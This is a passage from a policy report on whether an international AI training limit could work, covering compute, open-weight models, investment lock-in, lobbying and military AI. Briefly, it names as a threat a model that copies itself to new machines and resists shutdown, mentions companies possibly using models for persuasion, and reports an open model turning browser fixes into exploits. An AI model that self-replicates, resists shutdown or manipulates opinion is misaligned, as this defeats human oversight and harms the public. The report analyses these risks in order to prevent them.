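Hidden developers may also gain less than these figures suggest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues) examined an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 and could account for less than a 100-fold gain in small training runs. Much of the rest came from methods that help more as a run gets larger. A secret cluster too small to attract attention would miss most of that benefit, and a treaty that stopped runs from growing would slow progress for everyone. The experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, so the result may not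 hold for larger ones.

Better training data, by contrast, makes a hidden project easier. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. In an early example that Epoch AI describes, the small model kept 97 per cent of the original's capability with 3 per cent of the training compute. A hidden project would therefore be much easier if someone else had already built a dangerous model and the project could get access to it.

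Barnett rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a method. Governments could restrict further research, and a secret programme might attract notice if it recruited from the few people able to advance the frontier. But inspectors would have to interview researchers about their work and check that no state ran a classified programme. If AI systems could do the research themselves, watching human researchers would no longer be enough.

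### Models that nobody can prove are gone

Some risks remain even after every training run has stopped. Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly, substantially help to develop another model that could, or be modified to do either. Barnett rates creating such a model as almost impossible to reverse, even if its developer never releases it.

Nobody could prove that such a model was gone, because developers ordinarily copy a model across many chips during training and save versions along the way. They could also extract the weights from supposedly secure hardware more easily than a thief could. Once such a model existed, an agreement would have to control who ran it, even on small clusters, as well as who trained new ones.

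Barnett gives the same rating to the release of a dangerous model's weights and to the release of a model that can copy itself to new machines and resist shutdown. These are the technical developments on Barnett's list that a treaty would most need to prevent in advance.

### How far capability had spread by December 2026

Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identified the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each open model's score on a common index. On 3 December, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open model, was 177 days behind.

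Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average of four months for the first part of 2026. For cyberattacks, where the danger is more direct, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from UK AISI, the British government body that tests AI models, found a lag of four to seven months in July, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The companies may also have stronger unreleased models, in which case the true lags are longer than all these estimates.

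Public tests probably overstate how capable open models are, because developers can prepare for them. Amazon (2026) published results for its model Ergo and competitors on both public and private tests. On a public coding benchmark, the open model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 78 per cent, ahead of the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at 71 per cent. On Amazon's private tasks, Kimi scored 59 per cent, while the two closed models scored 85 and 81. Mistral Large 4, from France, scored 59 per cent on the public benchmark and 39 on the private tasks. Amazon chose the private tasks, and its own model did best among the open ones, but the gap between open and closed models is too large to dismiss for that reason.

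The lag of three to seven months between closed models and comparable downloadable ones gives diplomats very little time. If a closed model did something alarming enough to make leaders want a treaty, the public could download a comparable model within the year unless someone stopped that model's release. In 2026, Washington and Beijing took four months just to get from agreeing to talk to announcing an incident channel.

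However, few companies make the leading open models, and most of them are in China or the United States. The two countries' governments could do a lot to prevent a dangerous release if they wanted to. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reported that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models did not appear to cover open ones at the time.

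Computing power had spread much less than models had. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which does not count every chip, puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5 per cent and falling. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) puts the Chinese share at around 10 per cent, still far behind the United States.

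The amount of compute that inspectors would have to find can grow even as its share of the total falls. The share outside the five American companies fell from 37 to 29 per cent, but the total at least tripled over the same period, so the amount outside them more than doubled. Barnett is concerned with the amount, because a hidden cluster needs only enough chips for one dangerous run.

Chinese chip-making was still far behind. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Nvidia had 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, and got nearly three times as much compute from each unit of it. That implies Nvidia produced roughly 200 times as much compute as Huawei. By 2028, Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11-fold and the gap in compute per unit of memory to grow to 9-fold, which would still leave Nvidia producing about 100 times as much compute.

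Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as the $2.5 billion in the smuggling case would buy. By Epoch AI's estimates, that is 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

Some of the spread is a policy choice. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, calculated in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. Washington cleared sales to ten Chinese firms in May 2026. Such exports would make China a more equal partner in a treaty, but they wouldn't increase the number of countries that need to agree, because no training limit could work without China anyway.

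### How many governments would have to sign?

Economists have long argued that larger groups find it harder to cooperate. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), Mancur Olson reasoned that when a benefit goes to everyone, each member of a large group has an incentive to let the others provide it. Small groups do better, particularly if one or two members gain enough to provide the benefit themselves.

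The economist Scott Barrett applied similar reasoning to treaties in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), and a simple version of the model shows how participation can stall. Suppose there are 100 identical states. Each state that restrains itself loses 5 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 2. A state acting alone has a net loss of 3. Two acting together lose 1 each, but three gain 1 each. A fourth would lose 5 and gain only 2 by joining, so it stays out. If one of the three left, the other two would stop restraining themselves, so none of them leaves.

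The treaty therefore ends up with three members, each gaining 1, although each state would gain 195 if all 100 joined. It would also have three members if there were 10 states or 200. In this model, the spread of AI does not make a small group of states less willing to sign, but it leaves more of the world's AI outside the treaty.

AI differs from the model in two important ways. First, states are far from identical. A chart by the writer Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database of notable models, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models, which makes them more like Olson's small group than a hundred equal states. Second, the model leaves out rewards and punishments. Scott Barrett credited much of the success of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-destroying chemicals, to its restrictions on trade with countries that stayed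 out. Restricting access to advanced chips could serve a similar purpose while so few companies make them.

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly all other states. It could offer them security and access to AI infrastructure, and impose sanctions on those that refused to join. Writing in 2025, they estimated that if the United States halted alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A halt by both countries without the rest of the world would probably last a couple of years. If that is right, the two governments could agree first and recruit others afterwards, but they would have to act quickly.

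The history of nuclear weapons gives this plan some support. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Despite their rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union worked out the Non-Proliferation Treaty together, and almost every state eventually joined, including Germany, Japan and others that could have built a bomb. American promises to defend allies gave several of those countries less reason to want a bomb.

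The nuclear regime also survived exceptions that an AI agreement might not. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. Iraq joined but ran a secret weapons programme, and inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Restraint by other countries was still useful, because one more nuclear state does not make a war certain. If a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, one country outside the agreement could be enough to cause it. Nuclear inspectors also had an advantage because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which nobody can copy. AI chips are scarce in a similar way, but model weights can be copied.

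Barnett argues that the plan would be weaker if frontier development spread to countries that neither the United States nor China can easily influence, or if more states stopped aligning themselves with either one. A new AI power could then demand large concessions for joining, since the others' restraint would achieve little without it. Neither change had gone far by late 2026, so the bargaining problem was still mostly between the United States and China.

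### Could fear of others make leaders more willing?

The spread of AI may also give governments a reason to cooperate, as the spread of nuclear weapons did. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates. Criminals could use such a model against the United States or China. Leaders who are confident they can manage their own companies' AI may be much less comfortable with models that anyone can download.

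Fear of criminals or smaller states gaining powerful AI would not necessarily make the two countries at the frontier accept limits on themselves. It gives them reason to restrict chip sales and the release of model weights, but they may also want stronger models for their own defence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five states that already had nuclear weapons keep them. An AI agreement driven by the same motive might control everyone except the two frontier countries, where the most dangerous models would probably appear first.

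Capable models have spread faster than the chips needed to train new ones, which gives some grounds for hope. Leaders could become alarmed by what others are doing while most of the hardware is still in places that inspectors can find. How long they would then have to act depends on how fast algorithms improve. For a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today, the requirement would fall to 10²² in a little over two years at the fastest rate Barnett cites and in more than eight at the slowest. Even Scher and colleagues would stop monitoring at that level.

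## Do investment and industry interests make restraint harder over time?

Past spending on AI can make restraint harder, even if everyone acts rationally, because it can change what people stand to gain or lose in the future. The amount already spent is not in itself a reason to resist a limit on training. It is a sunk cost, meaning money the company cannot get back, so a rational manager ignores it and compares only future income with future expense. If a half-finished data centre would lose money from now on, its owner should abandon it, whether it has cost $1 billion or $10 billion so far.

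### How the past can bind rational people

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), by the economist W. Brian Arthur, gives the standard account of lock-in. In Arthur's model, people choose one after another between two technologies, and each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Suppose half of them value technology A at 10 and B at 8, the other half value A at 8 and B at 10, and every earlier adopter adds 1 to a technology's value. At first, people choose the one they prefer. But if several people who prefer A happen to arrive in a row and A gets three adopters ahead, even those who prefer B get more from A, so everyone afterwards chooses A. The chance order of early adopters therefore settles the outcome permanently, even though sunk costs play no part in anyone's choice.

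The political scientist Paul Pierson argued in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000) that politics is especially prone to path dependence, in which early choices become harder to reverse over time. Poor policies rarely face the kind of competition that draws customers away from poor products. People who gain from a policy can use the power it gives them to protect it, and politicians seldom accept immediate drawbacks for benefits that arrive after the next election. Pierson also stressed that a small early event can matter more than a large later one. If that applies to AI, a training limit is easiest to adopt before many people have money or jobs that depend on larger training runs.

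The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied in *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995) that people rarely stay stuck with a bad choice they could fix, because anyone who sees a better one can profit by organising the switch. This argument is weaker for a limit on AI training, because the main benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, would go to everyone and no investor could charge for it.

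### Debts that need future revenue

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect to spend $720–740 billion on capital investments in 2026, up from the roughly $640 billion they projected in January. They spent over $515 billion in the first nine months, about a quarter of all the capital spending in their history. Some of this spending has little to do with AI. For example, about a third of Amazon's third-quarter spending went to businesses other than its cloud division.

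The four companies are running short of spare cash. Their combined free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was $62 billion over the latest twelve months, down 70 per cent from a year earlier. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta. Big technology companies have therefore borrowed heavily. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue over $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 total. Their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. These commitments include, for instance, a technology company's guarantee of the lease on a data centre that a separate company borrowed to build.

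A company that borrows to build a data centre needs future income to pay interest every year, and its lenders lose money if it can't pay, whereas a shareholder who paid in cash has already spent the money. Google also had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September, more than four times its expected capital spending for the year. Its suppliers may have hired workers and borrowed money because of those orders.

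The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warns that stress in one area is increasingly likely to spread. The Bank also thinks AI companies' commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue. A treaty that stopped stronger models would probably lower those expectations immediately. Pension funds own many of the shares and bonds involved, so a finance minister with no particular sympathy for AI companies might still oppose the treaty, or at least want it phased in.

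The same borrowing gives other people a reason to welcome restraint. The Bank thinks demand for AI capital may be pushing up interest rates around the world, which makes loans more expensive for governments, households and other businesses. But each of them would gain only a little from cheaper credit, while a bondholder could lose a lot, so bondholders are more likely to organise.

### One data centre under two agreements

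How much investors would lose depends on what an agreement bans. Barnett would let people keep running existing models, partly to reduce the cost of restraint. The following example compares this limit with a stricter one that would also shut down existing models.

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, with $6.5 billion going to servers and networking and $3.5 billion to the building. Google reported the same proportions for its technical infrastructure in the third quarter. The other figures are invented. On opening day, the company expects future profits worth $12 billion in today's money: $7 billion from running existing models, $3 billion from training stronger ones, and $2 billion from the extra demand those stronger models will bring. It still owes lenders $6 billion.

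| Value in billions of dollars | No agreement | Ban on training stronger models | Ban on running existing models too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running existing models | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Chips meant for training | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Extra demand from stronger models | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Building converted to ordinary computing | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **12** | **8** | **2** |
| Left for lenders | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Left for shareholders | 6 | 2 | 0 |

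Under the ban on training, the owner switches the training chips to running existing models. Every other owner does the same, so prices fall and the chips keep only a third of their value. Under the stricter ban, the chips are worth almost nothing because any buyer would face the same ban, but the building and its power connection still have some use. The data centre keeps two-thirds of its value under the training ban and one-sixth under the stricter ban. The original $10 billion does not affect either result.

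The training ban cuts the data centre's value by a third. The lenders are paid first, so they get all their money back and have little reason to fight the ban. The shareholders bear the whole loss, which is two-thirds of their stake. A training limit could therefore divide the people who finance AI, while a ban on running models would unite them in opposition.

The result changes if more of the expected income depends on models that don't exist yet. If only $4 billion of the $12 billion came from existing models and $5 billion came from demand for stronger ones, a training ban would leave $5 billion, which is less than the debt. Barnett notes that large investments assume continued progress. AI developers are probably more exposed to a ban than data-centre owners, who can rent their chips to anyone with a use for them. But the developer with the best existing model would no longer have to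 worry about a rival training a better one.

### Builders, neighbours and users

Goldman Sachs estimates that data centres have added 319,000 construction jobs in the United States (Lichtenberg, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, 2026). IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) dates that growth from 2022. Builders would lose from either agreement in the example, since few companies would need new sites if nobody could train larger models. Construction work ends when the building opens, so builders depend much more on the next project than on anything already built. Goldman also counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI, and the affected workers may well favour restraint.

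The American elections of November 2026 suggest that regions do not become attached to the industry as it grows, since the places with the most data centres do not appear to be among its firmest supporters. Voters backed restrictions or bans in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Ohio, which has more than 200 working data centres, held 21 of those votes, and 71 per cent of Ohioans in an October poll favoured a temporary ban on building more. In Texas, the newly elected senator James Talarico wants to end a tax break for data centres that is projected to cost $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

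These votes are poor evidence of support for a treaty, because people complained mostly about electricity, water, land and noise, and the measures probably came up where opponents had already organised. A company that cannot build in Ohio may build in another state or country, and if many companies went abroad, inspectors would have to deal with more governments. Still, the votes are evidence against the idea that building a data centre makes people nearby defend the industry.

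Users may be harder to win over to restraint. A hospital that replaced its typists with a model that writes up doctors' notes would have to hire and train people again if it lost the model. Barnett rates society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse but the influence of AI companies as reversible. That seems reasonable, because voters can vote out an industry-friendly legislator in one election, while thousands of organisations would need years to rebuild their old ways of working.

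A ban on training would leave the hospital with its model. The hospital would give up only future improvements, and people usually resent that less than losing something they already use. The model's information would gradually go out of date, but Barnett's plan could permit small training runs, which might be enough to refresh it. Dependence on existing models therefore gives governments a strong reason not to ban their use, but a weaker reason to reject limits on training.

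### What the political money has bought

AI companies and investors have also spent heavily on American elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million (Stan, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was another large donor. The network wants light regulation and one set of national rules that overrides state laws. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) describes a strategy of punishing lawmakers who push for state rules.

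The industry spent on both sides. A rival network, Public First, has significant backing from the AI developer Anthropic and supports stronger safeguards. In a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to another candidate who had campaigned on AI safety.

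After that race the networks became more cautious. Using campaign finance records, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent, who called her "Data Center Darline", won. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts the combined spending of cryptocurrency and AI committees at $250 million and finds that most of their spending in competitive races backed losing candidates.

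Election results don't reflect all political influence. A legislator who fears an expensive campaign may never propose a strict law, so it never comes to a vote. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency committees' power in Congress comes from this fear, which their losses have now weakened. Lobbyists also work between elections. Chatham House reports that the digital industry's spending on lobbying in Brussels grew by over 50 per cent in four years, to $175 million in 2025. It also reports that France and Germany, worried about competitiveness, weakened the European Union's rules for general-purpose models.

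None of these campaigns was about an international training limit, so nobody knows how hard the companies would fight one. Barnett expects them to lobby against it and perhaps to use their own models for persuasion. As an early warning, Barnett cites an AI-generated news site that was devoted to discrediting critics and that an AI company apparently funded.

### Chips wear out, and share prices fall

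An investment in AI chips loses value quickly. Google depreciates its servers and networking equipment over six years, and its data-centre buildings over seven to 40. If the servers in the example lose value evenly over six years and the building over 20, only about $2.5 billion of the original $10 billion is left on the books after six years, all of it in the building. Climate researchers worry about "carbon lock-in" partly because a coal plant can run for decades. AI companies, by contrast, have to keep buying chips to keep the same amount of money at stake.

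So far the four companies have been buying chips much faster than their old ones wear out. Fitzgerald expects their capital spending to reach about a trillion dollars in 2027. A company that already has a building and a power connection can also install the next generation of chips sooner and more cheaply, which is close to what Arthur meant by increasing returns.

Governments could reduce investors' losses by announcing a limit now and applying it only after today's chips have worn out, but the delay might make the limit useless. At the middle estimate of algorithmic progress, the compute needed for a given capability would fall a millionfold in six years, and even at the slowest estimate it would fall more than 700-fold. Governments that want the limit to work would probably do better to start sooner and compensate some owners.

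A market crash could also weaken the opposition. In one week of November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology firms, lost more than $4 trillion in value, though prices partly recovered. If investors stopped expecting stronger models to create extra demand, the owner in the example would lose that $2 billion before any treaty, and the treaty would then cost the owner $2 billion instead of $4 billion. Companies would also have less money to spend on politics.

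However, a crash could make enforcement harder. Bankrupt owners would sell their chips to whoever would pay, and inspectors might lose track of the chips. If a government rescued the lenders, it could end up with a financial interest in AI revenue. The best time to negotiate might be a short period after the crash, before the bankruptcy sales or the rescue.

### When companies ask for rules

Companies sometimes come to favour limits on their own products. DuPont was the largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans, and it opposed strict controls for about a decade. In 1986 it accepted the idea of international limits, but in early March 1988, after governments had negotiated the Montreal Protocol, its chairman still told US senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month, DuPont promised to stop making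 CFCs altogether.

James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe, in *There's Money in the Air* (1997), explain DuPont's change of position on CFCs largely as business strategy. DuPont was well placed to sell substitutes, but they cost more, and customers would not switch while cheap CFCs remained on sale. Unlike American rules alone, an international agreement would also bind DuPont's foreign competitors. Profit was probably not the whole explanation, because new scientific evidence also arrived in March 1988. DuPont could afford to change, since CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue.

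Anthropic may be a partial parallel. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates thought this provision weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and objected that the draft would override some state laws. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

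The bill shows that a leading developer will accept some federal power over its models. The company may also be trying to get mild rules in place of strict ones, and the draft alone isn't enough to tell which motive matters more. Either way, this is a much smaller concession than DuPont's promise to end a product. Frontier models are Anthropic's main business, and it has no obvious substitute to sell if governments stop their development. Google, Amazon and Microsoft are more like DuPont in one respect, because they have other large businesses. A training limit might appeal to a company that already had the best model and expected to lose its lead.

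### Lock-in or ordinary lobbying?

Companies would lobby against costly rules to protect future profits even if they had invested nothing yet, so their opposition alone is not evidence of lock-in. If lock-in is real, resistance should grow as investment accumulates and spread to people who had no prior stake in AI, such as lenders, electricity suppliers and finance ministers. It should also continue after the companies cut their political spending.

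Researchers could test whether investment makes restraint harder by tracking legislators' positions before and after a large data centre opens in their district. If legislators become more hostile to limits on AI only after the opening, the investment has probably changed their interests. If they were just as hostile before, the company may have chosen a friendly district. A similar comparison across countries could test whether governments whose financial systems hold more AI debt resist limits more strongly than governments with similar ambitions but less debt.

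Negotiators could learn more about why investors oppose limits on AI by offering to exempt existing chips and models. Investors who mainly want to protect what they have already built should then drop much of their opposition. If investors fight just as hard against a rule that affects only future training runs, they are defending profits they hope to make, and would have done so at any stage.

The evidence up to December 2026 fits ordinary lobbying better than lock-in among voters. Ohio has many data centres and a public that wants fewer, and the largest AI political committee did badly where it competed openly. Trump cited the American lead and the needs of innovation to explain his reluctance to add guardrails, and did not mention bondholders. Lock-in looks most plausible in the financial system, because borrowing has grown fast and spread widely. But no government has yet rejected a training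 limit by arguing that its banks or pension funds could not bear the loss.

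## Does military use of AI make arms control harder?

Armed forces can come to depend on AI as companies do, and they have secrets as well as money to protect. Some specialists therefore want governments to restrict dangerous military uses of AI before their forces rely on them. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) gives both sides of the argument about early arms control, meaning agreements between states to limit the weapons they develop, own or use. An early ban can be easier to achieve because no state's security depends on the weapon yet and no officials inside the armed forces are defending it. It can also be harder, because nobody knows how useful the weapon will be, and governments hesitate to give up something that might win a war.

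### How armed forces come to depend on a weapon

Militaries start to depend on a weapon when it proves useful in an exercise or a war, because commanders then know what they would lose without it. They build doctrine, their standard ways of fighting, around it and train people to match. Emelia Probasco described an American example in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. An army corps using an AI system called Maven needed about 20 people to choose targets, compared with about 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If the army reassigned the people it no longer needed for this work, it would take years to train replacements, so giving up the software would be much harder than never having adopted it.

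Once a military relies on an AI system, officers have built careers on it and companies depend on the contracts, so both have reasons to defend it. The military also keeps the system secret, because an enemy who knew how it worked could learn to fool it. A government is less willing to sign a limit on a system that is useful, that its forces have trained with, and that has internal advocates. Secrecy also makes any limit harder to enforce.

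The legal scholar Sean Watts, whose work Scharre and Lamberth summarise, found that widely deployed weapons tend to be harder to regulate. But Watts and another legal scholar, Rebecca Crootof, give more weight to how effective a weapon is. Armies adopt the weapons that work best, so governments might refuse to ban a widely used weapon because it is effective, and might have refused just as firmly before anyone deployed it. Showing that dependence itself matters therefore requires evidence from useful weapons that had not yet been adopted, or from less useful weapons in wide use.

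### Early bans and late bans

| Weapon and date of limit | Use before the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Crossbows, 1139 | Already in use | Armies ignored the ban |
| Bombs dropped from balloons, 1899 | Almost none | Several major powers did not renew the ban in 1907 |
| Gas shells, 1899 | None in a major war | Armies used gas widely in the First World War |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit, 1967 | None | No known violation |
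| Nuclear weapons on the seabed, 1971 | None | No known violation |
| Long-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Thousands deployed | Both sides made the agreed cuts |
| Chemical weapons, 1925 and 1993 | Very wide | Most states complied, but Iraq and Syria used them |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Prototypes, and a few for sale | The ban has held so far |

The ban on blinding lasers is the favourite example of people who want to act early. By 1995 a Chinese company was advertising such a laser for export, and the US Army was developing its own, until the Pentagon cancelled the project that October. But the ban required little of armies, because it covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently. Soldiers may still use "dazzlers", which blind someone temporarily. Scharre and Lamberth attribute part of the ban's success to this narrow scope.

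The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and the Seabed Treaty of 1971 also required little. They banned nuclear weapons in orbit and on the ocean floor, but these would have added little because the United States and the Soviet Union could already destroy each other with missiles on land and in submarines, which neither treaty restricted. This fits the idea that states protect the weapons they already rely on, but it equally fits the simpler idea that they give up what they don't need.

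Early bans on more valuable weapons did badly. In 1899, governments meeting in The Hague agreed not to drop bombs from balloons for five years. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, France, Germany and Russia did not join, although no aeroplane had yet dropped a bomb in war. No air force existed to lobby against the ban, so the prospect of a useful weapon was apparently enough to keep them out. The 1899 ban on gas covered shells but not canisters, so Germany released gas from canisters in 1915.

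Limits can also work after a weapon has become central to a country's defence. In 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union signed START, agreeing to cut their long-range nuclear arsenals to 6,000 warheads each under the treaty's counting rules. Whole branches of both armed forces existed to operate these weapons. The treaty was possible partly because each side kept enough warheads to deter the other and only two governments had to agree.

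Inspectors could also count missiles. An earlier treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). But these agreements did not last, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

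Chemical weapons are stronger evidence that a widely used weapon can still be controlled. Armies used gas on a huge scale in the First World War, yet most states later gave it up, and in 2023 the United States destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles. Gas still had military value, because soldiers who fear it must fight in masks, which slow them down and spoil their aim. Scharre and Lamberth think most states gave it up because of the suffering it causes and because they feared that enemies would use it in return.

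A government can even end its country's dependence on a weapon by paying the suppliers to accept the change. Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried guns when Japan invaded Korea in 1592. In 1607, Japan's new government told all gunsmiths to move to one city. It then ordered very few guns and paid the gunsmiths whether they made any or not. Japan largely did without guns for the next 250 years. But Japan had ended its civil wars and faced little threat from abroad, whereas the American and Chinese armed forces each plan for a war with the other.

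A technology's military usefulness seems to matter more than timing in these cases. Governments find it harder to accept limits on a technology they depend on, but they have done so when both sides could keep a rough balance and check on each other. They may be less able to do that with AI.

### Inspecting something that armies use everywhere

Almost all military technologies also have civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* examines 24 military technologies to find out when this dual use prevents arms control agreements. It considers how easily an outsider can tell military use from civilian use, and how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy (its "integration"). If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors need closer access. But if the technology is widely used, that access also exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement.

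| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles: best prospects for agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreement possible with limited inspections |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: agreement possible with intrusive inspections | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

Suppose two countries agree to limit armed drones. An inspector would have to visit civilian drone factories, because a civilian drone can look like a military one. The inspector might also learn there how many military drones the country could build in wartime, or find a weakness in drones that the agreement allows. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns much less about the rest of a country's armed forces, because nuclear technology usually stays separate from everything else. When a technology is widely used and its military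 versions are hard to tell from civilian ones, Vaynman and Volpe call it a "dead zone" for arms control.

Integration can grow over time. The first satellites did a few surveillance and scientific jobs, but armies and businesses now use them constantly. This growth supports the argument for acting early better than the weapons bans do. When only one military office uses AI, an inspector who examines its computers learns only about that office. Once the military also uses AI to plan supplies, sort intelligence and direct drones, an inspector could learn how the country would fight. Vaynman and Volpe do not claim that technology alone determines whether states agree, since politics matters too.

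Software is also hard to inspect. Scharre and Lamberth point out that a missile guided by AI can look identical to one that isn't, and that a state could install forbidden software as soon as inspectors left. They suggest restricting weapons and behavior that outsiders can observe. For example, states could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they carry, much as Cold War treaties limited missiles whether or not they carried nuclear warheads. States could also agree on how unmanned ships should behave near other ships. Neither method would reveal whether another country used AI in its nuclear command.

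A training threshold would avoid part of this problem because it would apply to civilian and military models alike. Inspectors would need to know how much compute a training run used, but not what the model was for. They would still have to check military data centres, where the same chips might be used to process intelligence or plan operations. If governments moved their largest training runs there, they would have a reason to keep inspectors out even if they were complying.

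### Maven in the Iran war

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to make software recognise objects in drone video. Palantir, an American data company, later built a much broader system, also called Maven, that combines information from many sources and helps officers choose targets. In 2025 the Pentagon raised the limit on Palantir's Maven contract to about $1.3 billion, and NATO bought its own version.

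The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Commanders who have fought at that speed would probably resist any rule that made them fight much more slowly.

One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Newsweek describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reports Palantir's response that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly used Anthropic's model Claude at the time. In The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026), Dario Amodei said that a human makes the final decision, but that he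 did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

Several of these accounts could be true at once. The software might have passed on an old record that listed the school as a military building, and an officer might have approved the strike without checking. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so outsiders could not tell whether AI was to blame. If an investigation found that it was, public anger might make governments more willing to accept limits. That is less likely while the findings stay secret.

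The Pentagon also wants AI to help commanders understand what is happening across all its forces. Fujimoto and Benz describe its plan to connect sensors and commanders on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, and to use AI to interpret the information. One of the plan's five main tasks is to connect the systems that the United States uses to command its nuclear forces. AI could then shape what a president sees before deciding whether to launch, though the plan does not put AI in charge of that decision. In 2025, the US Government Accountability Office recommended that the Pentagon find a way to measure its progress, so the work may be less advanced than the plan suggests.

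China's armed forces expect AI to change war as much as computer networks did, and call the result "intelligentized" warfare. China said in its 2019 defence white paper that such warfare was on the horizon, and in 2022 the Communist Party called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent weapons. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its commanders adopted this doctrine before they had tested AI in one. They could still change their minds more easily than officers who have already won battles with AI. But they have been able to watch the Iran war, and American success there may have strengthened their belief in military AI.

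### Summits and the talks on autonomous weapons

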